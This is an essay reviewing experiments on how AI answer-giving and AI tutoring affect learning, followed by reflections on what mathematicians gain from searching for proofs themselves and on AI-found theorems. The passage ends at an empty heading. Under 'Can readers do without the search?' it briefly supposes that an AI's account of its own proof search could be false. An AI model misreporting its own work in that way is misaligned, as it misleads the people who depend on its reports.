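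The records of study time and the test answers also come from different sets of students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried their homework were the ones who did poorly on the test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is useful mainly because its results fit those of the experiments and come from students doing their ordinary work.

### Why people did worse

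The simplest explanation is that people who got the answers from AI missed out on practice. A student who copies the equation of a line hasn't practised finding one. This would explain why GPT Base did harm and GPT Tutor did not, since students with GPT Tutor still had to do much of the work.

These results are consistent with the evidence that worked examples help beginners, because those beginners read the solutions and usually solved similar problems too. Someone who types "answer?" and copies a fraction into a box hasn't studied a solution. The two programmers who questioned the AI about its code, and those who asked for explanations along with their code, were doing something much closer to studying a worked example.

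Shen and Tamkin's explanation, that people learn by running into errors and fixing them, overlaps with the first. People without AI had their biggest advantage on the questions about bugs, which gives this explanation some support. Comparing the six groups suggests that fixing errors matters more than running into them. People who kept asking the AI to find their bugs had the lowest scores, while those who fixed their own did well. The students in the Turkish control classes also made plenty of errors, earning only 28 marks out of 100 in practice against 42 for those with GPT Base, but they still did better in the exam. They resemble the pupils in the productive-failure experiments, who learned from problems they couldn't solve.

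The third explanation is that people give up sooner after getting help. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. When an AI has been finishing problems in seconds, a problem that takes two minutes may feel unreasonably long. People who never work alone may also not learn what they can do. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them directly. The extra skipping was clear in the reading experiment and in the flawed first experiment on fractions, but uncertain in the better second fractions experiment.

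If people did worse because they missed practice or never fixed an error, they may understand less. If they did worse because they stopped trying, they may understand as much as before but be unwilling to show it for a fixed payment. Liu and colleagues could test which explanation is right by paying for correct answers on the final problems, or by bringing people back the next day. If the gap disappeared, the AI would have reduced people's motivation more than their understanding.

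The evidence suggests different causes in different studies. Lost practice best fits the results from the students in Turkey, since their exam closely matched the practice and counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try. Lack of effort best fits the reading experiment. Programmers who wrote their own code had more practice and more errors, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

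### What the scores leave out

All three experiments tested people within minutes of practice, so they don't show whether the losses would last a week or grow over months of use. The losses would disappear if the students who practiced without AI later forgot the material too. People might also learn to use AI better, as the students with GPT Tutor seem to have done over four sessions.

The experiments also provide little evidence about experts. The programmers had years of experience, but not with Trio. A mathematician who asks an AI to prove a routine lemma in her own field may lose nothing, because she has proved many like it and can quickly see how the proof works. She may lose more by giving the AI a problem that would have taught her something.

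Most of the tests measured whether people could get the right answer to a familiar kind of problem, which is only part of understanding. Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing the rest, because finding a bug requires some idea of why the code fails. A good question for the students in Turkey would be to find the line through (−2, 3) that is perpendicular to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 instead of parallel to it. Having memorised that parallel lines have equal slopes would not be enough to answer it, but a student who understood how slopes work could find that the new slope is −3/2 and the line is 3x + 2y = 0.

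The control groups weren't deriving results in any strong sense, either. They were applying methods a teacher had just shown them, doing sums they had learned at school, or following instructions for a new library. So the experiments are evidence that doing an exercise is better than having it done for you. They support the causal claim about deriving only indirectly, and they don't support the strong claim at all.

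GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered questions in a chat window, while newer systems can carry out a whole programming task with almost no help from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with these, because writing a question to a chatbot at least makes you think about what you don't know. Nobody in their study used such a system, so this remains a prediction.

Finally, none of the experiments compared AI with another source of ready-made answers, such as a friend or the back of the book. Students who copied from those sources might have done just as badly in the exam, so the harm may come from copying rather than from AI itself. AI does, however, make copying easier and possible for almost any problem.

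## Trials of AI that explains, hints or tutors

An AI can also withhold the answer and help a student find it. If students guided this way understand a result as well as students who work it out alone, working it out alone has no special advantage for understanding. AI tutors have generally done better in trials than AI that just supplies answers. But most trials compare a tutor with ordinary lessons, and very few compare it with students working something out for themselves.

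### What a tutor does

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, describe a tutor called NUMI, which appears beside the exercises on a maths website for American middle schools. A pupil who doesn't know where to begin can click "Help me get started". The tutor then offers two possible first steps, one correct and the other based on a common mistake. For 3/4 ÷ 2/5, for example, it might ask which fraction to turn upside down. The pupil chooses, the tutor explains why the choice was right or wrong, and the pupil finishes the problem (3/4 × 5/2 = 15/8). The button then disappears until the pupil has attempted two more questions. A pupil who submits a wrong answer goes through the problem with the tutor one step at a time.

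Like GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment, NUMI withholds the answer and asks for an attempt. The attempt shows where the pupil went wrong, which matters because a pupil who turned the wrong fraction upside down needs different help from one who can't multiply fractions. A good tutor also helps less as the pupil improves, because help, like worked examples, stops being useful once the pupil can do without it. NUMI does this only crudely, by limiting use of its button.

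A pupil who follows such hints does more of the work than one who reads a solution, but hasn't derived the method. Choosing between two first steps is much easier than thinking of one, and a pupil who guesses will be right half the time.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

One of the most encouraging trials, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), tested Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's Gemini chatbot respond mainly with questions. It ran in Sierra Leone in autumn 2025 with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the other classrooms had their usual lessons.

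Teachers ran the Gemini lessons. They introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts. The pupils then worked in pairs, one typing while the other took notes. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned.

At the end of the term, pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a test written by an outside company. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true gain could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Without an adjustment for pupils' earlier scores, the estimate falls to 0.216 and is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment seems reasonable, though, because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind.

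The effect also varied widely between pupils. Those in grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than their peers in ordinary lessons. However, only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google estimated that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below it.

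*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the overall gain of 0.258 standard deviations, achieved in eight weeks, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it implies that a typical year of school in such countries raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. In this trial, the pupils in ordinary lessons made almost no measurable progress between the two tests, so the pupils using Gemini didn't have to learn much to outperform them.

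Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and solutions in 2%. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of the messages in the first week to 6% in the last. These figures don't show, as Ghahramani concludes, that "the cognitive heavy lifting remains with the student", because a pupil can answer a guiding question with a guess. Google also couldn't match conversations to test scores, since pupils shared devices, and it used a Gemini model to classify the messages. It had restricted the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning, so they couldn't get the answer from the ordinary chatbot, as a student doing homework usually can.

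Still, the gain is probably real, and the AI rarely gave solutions. The cause of the gain is less certain, because pupils in the Gemini classrooms also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and reportedly rushed to attend the lessons.

### Adding up the studies

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, began 2026 convinced by the few good studies then available that AI without guardrails was bad for learning. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) says he has since read 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and become more hopeful. He counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative.

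Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make such a tally too favourable. Deming therefore looked separately at the 14 studies he could confirm were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plans before collecting data. Nine of these (64%) were positive, three were mixed or null and two were negative. Of all 75 studies, 65% were positive.

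The match is reassuring but weak evidence. With only 14 studies, the underlying share of positive results could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 84%. Researchers don't have to write up a preregistered trial that fails, and Deming would have missed any they didn't write up. The tally also counts tiny and huge experiments equally, and covers AI for feedback and writing as well as for learning.

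Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from Stanford. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education that they collected, they judged that 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. They found that AI was more likely to help students who used it to understand new material than students who had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more both at the end and a week later. In several other trials, AI that explained or gave hints was no better than a textbook or an ordinary practice website.

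Deming's count and the Stanford review don't really conflict. If AI helps in about two trials out of three, it helps more often than not, but a school can't count on it. Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoy learning with AI more even when they learn no more from it, so their enthusiasm isn't a good guide to how much they learn. It's also unclear from the studies whether any gains last. When researchers retested students and found a lasting gain, they had usually waited between three days and a week.

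### A tutor that lowered grades

The University of Maryland built an AI tutor and asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it before giving it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their course websites. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor had selected.

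When the researchers compared sections of the same course, students in sections with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, which would put an average student at about the 36th percentile. Their activity on the course website, which included posting in discussions, taking quizzes and handing in assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

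Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, welcomes the trial as careful work that education badly needs, although the title suggests some doubt about the result. There are good reasons for doubt. The researchers randomly assigned instructors, not students, so one strict marker could lower a whole class's grades, and with only 30 instructors such differences may not average out. When the researchers included courses that were similar but not identical, the estimated loss fell to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, another version of the paper, gives only the larger estimate.

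Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. If an instructor gives marks for quizzes and discussion posts, students who stop doing them will get a lower grade even if they understand the subject just as well. A better measure would have been a common exam, marked by people who didn't know which students had the tutor.

The drop in participation is harder to explain away. Some of it may be harmless, since a student who asks the tutor about a deadline doesn't need to open the course page. But Jing Liu and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why students submitted less work. Students who used the tutor were also more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

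The trial may not have tested guided learning, though. Instructors could set the tutor to explain things directly instead of guiding students towards an answer. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Many students therefore seem to have used the tutor to look things up. The trial is better evidence of what students do when a university offers them a tutor than of how guidance affects those who accept it.

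### A more hopeful study by the same researcher

Jing Liu released another study in the same month to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". It followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose teachers could set them problems on a website called Goblins. An AI tutor helped with each step by text, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or speaking through a cartoon of the pupil's teacher. Barshay (2026) describes both studies in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

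Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. But nobody assigned pupils to use it more, and as Barshay notes, those who did may have been keener on maths and might have scored higher anyway. So the two studies don't really contradict each other, and the Maryland trial is better evidence of an effect, despite its faults, because it was randomised.

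Whether a tutor helps may still depend on how it fits into students' work. In Deer Valley, teachers chose the problems that students worked on with the tutor. In Maryland, the tutor was offered alongside a course, and students could use it in place of other parts of the course. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the subjects and the tutors themselves.

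Getting pupils to use an AI tutor properly is hard, even in supervised lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils practised maths on the educational website Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that its developers had set to coach rather than give answers. The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy does without AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

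The tutor's design also affects how much other work students do. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) offered secondary students either a chatbot built around their curriculum or a generic one. The curriculum chatbot raised the share of the course module that students completed by 9.7 percentage points, while the generic one lowered it by 5.0. The curriculum chatbot raised scores on an immediate test by only 0.06 standard deviations, a gain the researchers attribute mainly to students doing more of the work.

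### What the comparison groups did

In most of these trials, the students without AI had ordinary lessons. In an early success at Harvard, by Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), fewer than 200 physics students learned a topic either from an AI tutor in their rooms or in their usual class. KQED reports that those with the tutor learned more than twice as much in less time. This result is useful to a university deciding how to teach physics, but students in a class learn mostly from a teacher, so even a large advantage over them doesn't show whether guided students understand as much as students who work things out alone.

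Oreopoulos and colleagues used a better comparison for judging what the AI itself adds. More than 6,000 pupils practised on the NUMI website for one lesson. All had the same videos and exercises, but half had an AI tutor, while the rest saw a worked solution whenever they got a question wrong. Some pupils in each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

A week later, everyone took a short test without help. The AI made almost no difference for pupils who had been free to move on during the lesson. Among those who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, pupils with the AI did about three percentage points better on one of the two questions they had practised for, a difference that was only marginally significant. The AI had slowed these pupils down during the lesson, but they were more likely to get the next question right after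 a mistake.

Three points is a small gain, but among pupils with neither AI nor the three-in-a-row rule, practising a topic raised the chance of getting that question right a week later by only about four points. As in Turkey, success during practice was a poor sign of what pupils had learned. The rule made pupils 29 points more likely to reach three correct answers in a row but did not improve their later scores.

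This comparison comes closer to the question, but it is between being guided and studying a solution. Neither group had to find a method, because the video had already taught it. The control classes in Turkey didn't have to find one either.

### Whether to think first

Deming advises doing your own thinking before turning to AI, which he says can then be an exceptional tutor and critic. Several experiments have tested similar advice by varying when students get help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the book, another had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without the book or the tutor, and earned money for each correct answer.

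Students who had the tutor throughout did best, scoring 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the book. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that students who read first and got the tutor later would do best, but they scored 0.13 higher than the book-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.21 gap between the two groups with a tutor narrowly missed statistical significance. The students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as they got the tutor, while the others gradually asked more as they read. The researchers think the bursts interrupted their learning.

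The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it. Nobody could take notes, which may have hurt the students who had only the book. In an English trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 14- and 15-year-olds who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered a text better than those who used only a chatbot, though they preferred the chatbot. Ten minutes with a textbook is also very different from ten minutes with one of Kapur's unsolved problems, because these students were reading an explanation from the start.

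Walker and colleagues describe four other trials that changed when or how students got help:

| What the researchers compared | Learners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and an explanation at once, or encouragement and hints first | 199 US college students | Those who got the answer at once scored higher |
| AI suggestions at once, only after the student's own attempt, or never | 97 US graduate students | No significant difference in learning |
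| Help from a tutor that stepped in, or only when the student asked | 90 US programming students | No significant difference in learning |
| A chatbot at all times, at times chosen by a program, or never | 105 university students in Spain | Chosen times beat constant access, but not having no chatbot |

The trial in the first row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that students should always find the answer themselves. The students who got hints first felt more independent and put in more mental effort, but they scored lower afterwards. Cognitive load theory would predict this for beginners. The trial doesn't show that copying is harmless, because the students who got the answer also got an explanation of it, as feedback on work they had submitted. In another trial in the review, students did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only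 the solution.

Most of these experiments are too small to show that two ways of learning are equally good. If you split 97 people into three groups, you will miss a difference of half a standard deviation between two of the groups about half the time. So when these experiments find "no significant difference", it remains largely unknown whether one way is better.

### The missing trial

None of these trials compares people who derived a result with people who reached it under guidance. A trial that did would need a result the learners don't already know but could derive. One candidate is the largest number of pieces you can get from a pizza with n straight cuts. The answer is 1 + n(n + 1)/2, because each new cut can cross all the earlier ones, so the first cut adds one piece, the second adds two, and so on.

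The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups and give each group an hour. One group would get only the question. Another would work with a tutor that responds to each attempt but never gives the next step. The third would get a full explanation and have to restate each step in their own words, and an AI would mark what they write, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Everyone would take the same unaided test a week later and again after several months. The test should be supervised so that nobody uses AI, and participants should be paid for correct answers so that they don't give up early. It would ask why the formula holds and what happens if two of the cuts don't cross (you get one piece fewer). It would also ask how many pieces you can get by cutting a melon with flat cuts. The same idea works there, because each new cut adds one piece for every region into which the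 earlier cuts divide its surface.

Many people in the group with only the question would fail to find the formula. Those who succeed are probably the most able, so a fair comparison has to include those who fail. But the comparison would then measure the effect of trying to derive a result rather than of deriving one.

A different design could show what finding a result oneself adds to understanding. Everyone would start alone, and a program would detect when someone was close, for example when they had noticed that the fourth cut adds four pieces but had not yet seen why. It would then show the reason to a randomly chosen half of these people and leave the other half to find it. Both halves would be equally able and equally close to the answer, and most of those left alone would probably find it.

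The researchers would need about 400 people in each group they compared to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They would also have to decide beforehand how small a difference they would count as no difference. Otherwise, they could mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that guidance is just as good. If the people who were shown the reason did as well with the melon as the people who found it, finding the last step would have added nothing that the test could detect, though the hour they all spent searching might still have taught them something.

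## What the search for a proof yields besides the proof

An hour of searching can teach people things that never appear in the solution. If two opposite corners are cut off an eight-by-eight grid, 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can't cover the 62 squares that remain. This can be proved by colouring the grid like a chessboard. Every domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes need 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut grid has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

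Whoever finds this proof will probably know several things that it leaves out. They may have started by counting the squares, which didn't help because 62 is even. They may have tried to cover the grid by hand a dozen times and noticed that the last two squares were never next to each other. That is a clue that it might help to colour the grid, which had no colours in the question. They may also have tried removing other squares and found that having equal numbers of black and white squares doesn't guarantee that dominoes can cover the grid. If you remove both neighbours of one corner from a full grid, plus two squares of the corner's own colour from elsewhere, 30 of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

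A person who finds a proof also learns which routes fail, which ideas the problem needed and which examples pointed to those ideas, and perhaps nobody learns these things when an AI finds the proof. But each discovery about the dominoes can be stated in a sentence or two, and a reader who has never tried the puzzle can follow it. The argument that searching gives the finder something special is stronger if the discoveries made in research mathematics are harder to put into words.

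### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 for his work in geometry, thought that mathematical understanding was hard to convey in writing. His *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, and as what you see when you look at the graph under an ever stronger microscope. He remembered absorbing each of these separately and working to reconcile it with the others. But the differences between them start to disappear when a writer turns them into precise definitions. Pictures get lost as well, because people are much better at imagining a shape than at drawing it.

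Thurston says that within a specialism, one mathematician can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another in minutes, while a talk on the same proof takes an hour and the paper takes hours or days to read. In person, two people can draw, gesture and stop at whatever is causing trouble. On paper, the writer has to translate the ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Experts look for the ideas behind the text, and once they find them they hardly need the details, much as someone who knows toasters can plug in a new one without reading the manual.

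Thurston learned that leaving the thinking out of papers can discourage others from working in a field. As a graduate student he began to work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems and published the most important. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it. Thurston believes that good questions remained, and he partly blames his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared and gave conclusions without the reflection that had led to them. For example, he would remark that a certain quantity measured the "helical wobble" of a foliation, and most readers had no idea what he meant. They also saw little credit left to win in the field.

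Thurston behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture states, roughly, that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved it for a large class of spaces. Hardly anyone else had the background to follow the proof. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes that would have taken an hour to explain to the analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. So he concentrated on teaching the background. He mailed course notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, and readers replied that the notes were beautiful and that one section had taken their seminar three weeks. Years later many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and some had published their own proofs of his theorem. Thurston concluded that people had mostly needed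 to learn his ways of thinking, not his proof. He also expected a proof of the full conjecture to take a different route from his, as Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002 and 2003 did.

This is one man's recollection of two fields, and it doesn't isolate the effect of explaining things well. Thurston also held back proofs about three-dimensional spaces, which left other people theorems to publish, and that alone might have kept them interested. He also had a reputation to defend. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that it was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used geometrization as an example of mathematics running ahead of its proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn call his essay extremely thoughtful but complain that it steers the discussion away from the need to get proofs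 into the written record. The seminars that lost three weeks to one section may be evidence of that need.

Even so, the essay is good evidence that someone who finds a proof can know a great deal that isn't in the published version, and can pass it on. The people on the mailing list hadn't made Thurston's search, but many of them learned to think about three-dimensional spaces as he did. Thurston himself wrote in 2010 that "the real satisfaction from mathematics is in learning from others," in a post that *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reprints.

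### Definitions that do the work

The search for a proof can produce new concepts. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, thinks a theorem is often just the visible sign of earlier conceptual work. His example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) is his own Theorem 0.5, which he ranks as his second-best result. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Writing down the statement was easy, he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra.

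Bessis later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his name. He now calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the earlier David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician. If he is right, someone who counts only theorems will miss much of what a search has produced. He says that research isn't always like this, and a mathematician choosing examples from his own career may remember the inspired days best. But the domino puzzle works the same way, since only counting remains once someone thinks of colouring the grid.

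New concepts also spread well. A 700-page book on the subject included Bessis's definitions and supplied many of the details he had never written out. Its readers could use the definitions without spending years looking for them. His best theorem did not spread this way. He announced it at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote down the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. As with foliations, other people could have learned what the discoverer knew but had too little reason to try.

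### People with an explanation, and an AI with a proof

People and an AI can also split the work of a search. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes a case from his own research in the slides for a 2026 talk, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*. He and two colleagues were studying the surface formed by all the straight lines on a cubic threefold, a three-dimensional shape given by an equation of degree three. They wanted to know the rank of a map attached to this surface, meaning the number of independent directions in the map's output. They could show that the rank was either 50 or 51. They tried for an hour or two to rule out 51 and failed, and none of the AI models could do it when asked directly.

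They then calculated some examples, which suggested that the direction was missing because it corresponded to a particular curve on the surface, made up of what geometers call lines of the second type. They asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove this conjecture, and it produced an essentially correct proof that combined several obscure facts about cubic threefolds.

The people in this case found an explanation without a proof, and the AI then found the proof. Someone who reads only that the rank is 50 doesn't learn where the number comes from or why it isn't 51. In spring 2026, Litt concluded that AI tools couldn't yet find such an explanation unaided. Models have become much stronger since, so that conclusion is weak evidence of what they can do now.

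An AI can also produce a correct proof without the idea that people value. Nikhil Srivastava contributed a problem to First Proof, a project that tests AI on research questions whose contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online. He and his students had an elegant proof that began with a big jump, redefining the problem. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Orzel recounts a talk in which Srivastava accepted that an AI's proof was correct but said that it "repulsed" him. He may have reacted this way partly because he preferred his own proof. But a reader who had only the AI's proof might never have learned that the problem could be redefined this way.

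Sometimes the AI finds the better idea, as in the proof that Liam Price got from GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Physics World, mathematicians had always started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing of the problem, while the model took another route that led to a proof in less than a page. Jared Duker Lichtman, quoted in Nature, compared the model's route to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". So experience with a problem can also mislead people. In this case, sixty years of work had taught the experts to start from a less useful framing.

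### Proving Euclid again

One elegant proof and one repulsive one are too few to show what AI proofs are usually like. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for a pattern by having AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement and a list of everything it could use: the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and the earlier propositions. They didn't give it Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

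Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between two AI runs but 0.37 between an AI proof and Heath's. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Heath's. When the models cited earlier propositions, these tended to come from further back in the book. They call this style "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

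Some of the gap may arise because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath often leaves a definition or an assumption unmentioned. The researchers classified about 68% of the Opus proofs as following the same path as Heath's and differing only in how finely they cited. Another 27% took a different path, more often where Heath's proof was long. Only 7% of the Fable 5.1 proofs took a different path. The habit of citing more distant propositions is harder to explain by the requirement to list everything. But Heath was the only human in the comparison, so we can't tell from it whether two human authors would have differed just as much.

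The study also did not test whether readers find such proofs harder to understand, though Li and colleagues suspect that they do. One of their examples suggests the opposite. Proposition 18 of Book V states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The proof in Heath's text is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. The AI proof uses none of them and relies instead on Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under this definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, m copies of a compare with n copies of b (as greater, equal or less) in the same way as m copies of c compare with n copies of d.

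You can check the proposition from this definition in a few lines. If n is greater than m, comparing m copies of a + b with n copies of b is the same as comparing m copies of a with n − m copies of b, because you can subtract m copies of b from each side. If n is not greater than m, the first side is always larger. The same is true of c and d, so the two ratios are equal. For many readers this will be a better explanation than Euclid's, which also assumes without proof that a certain fourth magnitude exists.

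However, a proof from the definitions doesn't show which earlier results are useful. Li and colleagues observe that mathematicians prove general results partly to save themselves and others effort later, whereas the models in this experiment treated everything on the list as equally available. A student who reads Heath sees which propositions are useful again and again. People who have spent a lot of time searching for proofs know which results are useful in their own field, and they pass on a little of that knowledge through their citations.

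### Helpful mistakes

An author's writing can also show where the search was difficult. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that AI-written mathematics has nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but often spends pages on trivialities and hurries through the new part of the argument, or even obscures it. It also tends not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. He expects this to improve, but thinks proofs could then have the problem of being too smooth.

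When human authors reach a step that gave them trouble, they tend to show it by apologising, proving a lemma with unusual care or changing notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. If an AI removes it along with the typos, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes he wrote when he was younger and very frustrated. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and in time he sought them out.

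Tao went on to become one of the best mathematicians of his generation, and other students may have struggled with the same page and given up. The story also shows that, with enough effort, a reader can learn how the person who found a proof thinks by reading what they wrote. And AI writing isn't always worse in the ways that matter. Litt once gave a model a draft in which he had only sketched the proofs of two lemmas, and raced it to complete them. He finished first, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he liked its handling of one step enough to use it in place of his own.

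If friction helps by marking the hard steps, an author can also mark them by writing "the obvious approach fails here" and explaining why. The author needs to know where readers struggle. People who found the proof can draw on their own difficulties with it, but a teacher who has taught it to three classes may know better.

### Can readers do without the search?

Human authors have always left most of the search out of their writing, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks the search is essential. Thurston did so in his papers on foliations, and textbooks leave out even more. Tao describes a slow process in which mathematicians restate an important result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Little trace of the original search remains by the end. The process generally makes the result easier for students to understand, and Tao considers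 it the most valuable stage of all. He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Someone who studied the proof for a year could pass that test without having found any of it.

Readers manage without doing the search themselves partly because they can ask the people who did it. Authors talk about their false starts in seminars and over lunch, and Tao would like them to write more of this down. He contrasts them with AI tools, whose route to a solution is opaque, especially when a company keeps the workings secret. The difference is real at present, but it lies in what gets recorded, and a company could keep the failed attempts and publish them.

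Raw attempts wouldn't be much use by themselves. When Litt and his colleagues tried to improve other parts of their paper with AI, they got dozens of pages of incorrect arguments, which he found difficult and unpleasant to sort through. You would learn less from a log of ten thousand failed attempts to cover the cut grid than from the single remark that the last two squares always have the same colour. Somebody has to work out why the attempts fail, and an AI could do this as well as a person could. It could report that equal numbers of black and white squares don't guarantee a covering, and give the isolated corner as a counterexample. A reader can check that without knowing whether the AI ever tried this route, so the explanation might be correct even if the AI's account of its own search is false.

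### What the searcher keeps

People who have searched for a proof do keep some advantages. Like Ana, they know why the approaches they gave up failed, and they have practised searching, which should help with the next problem. Thurston noticed that mathematicians who prove an important theorem usually become much more productive afterwards. He gives three reasons: they gain confidence, colleagues take them more seriously, and a breakthrough usually involves a way of thinking that works elsewhere too. Only the third comes from what they learned about the problem, and they can teach that way of thinking to others.

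The search may also yield something less definite. Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that he rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea and usually has to "marinate" in it for months, developing analogies and philosophies along the way. He wondered whether this mystical side of mathematics was only a way of compressing many ideas into a package that a person can digest. If so, the finder can pass the package on, but it may mean little to someone who hasn't seen what went into it. Thurston's readers had this problem with "helical wobble". To make sense of the phrase, they needed some of the examples he had in mind when he wrote it, and they could have worked through those without proving any of his theorems.

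## What an AI-found result is worth if no person derived it

Thurston's readers could at least ask him what "helical wobble" meant, but there may be nobody who could answer such questions about some of the biggest results of 2026. In September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) counts nearly 400 families of problems in the papers OpenAI released in October. In November Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000.

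People contributed to these results, but no person derived any of them in full. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Navier–Stokes announcement set off a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians had contributed. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof, but McBurnett quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Hadari and Koberda ask what mathematicians had gained when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Mathematicians could now explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, but they could not yet say why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead. People disagree about how much a theorem is worth without that understanding.

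### Solving as a proxy

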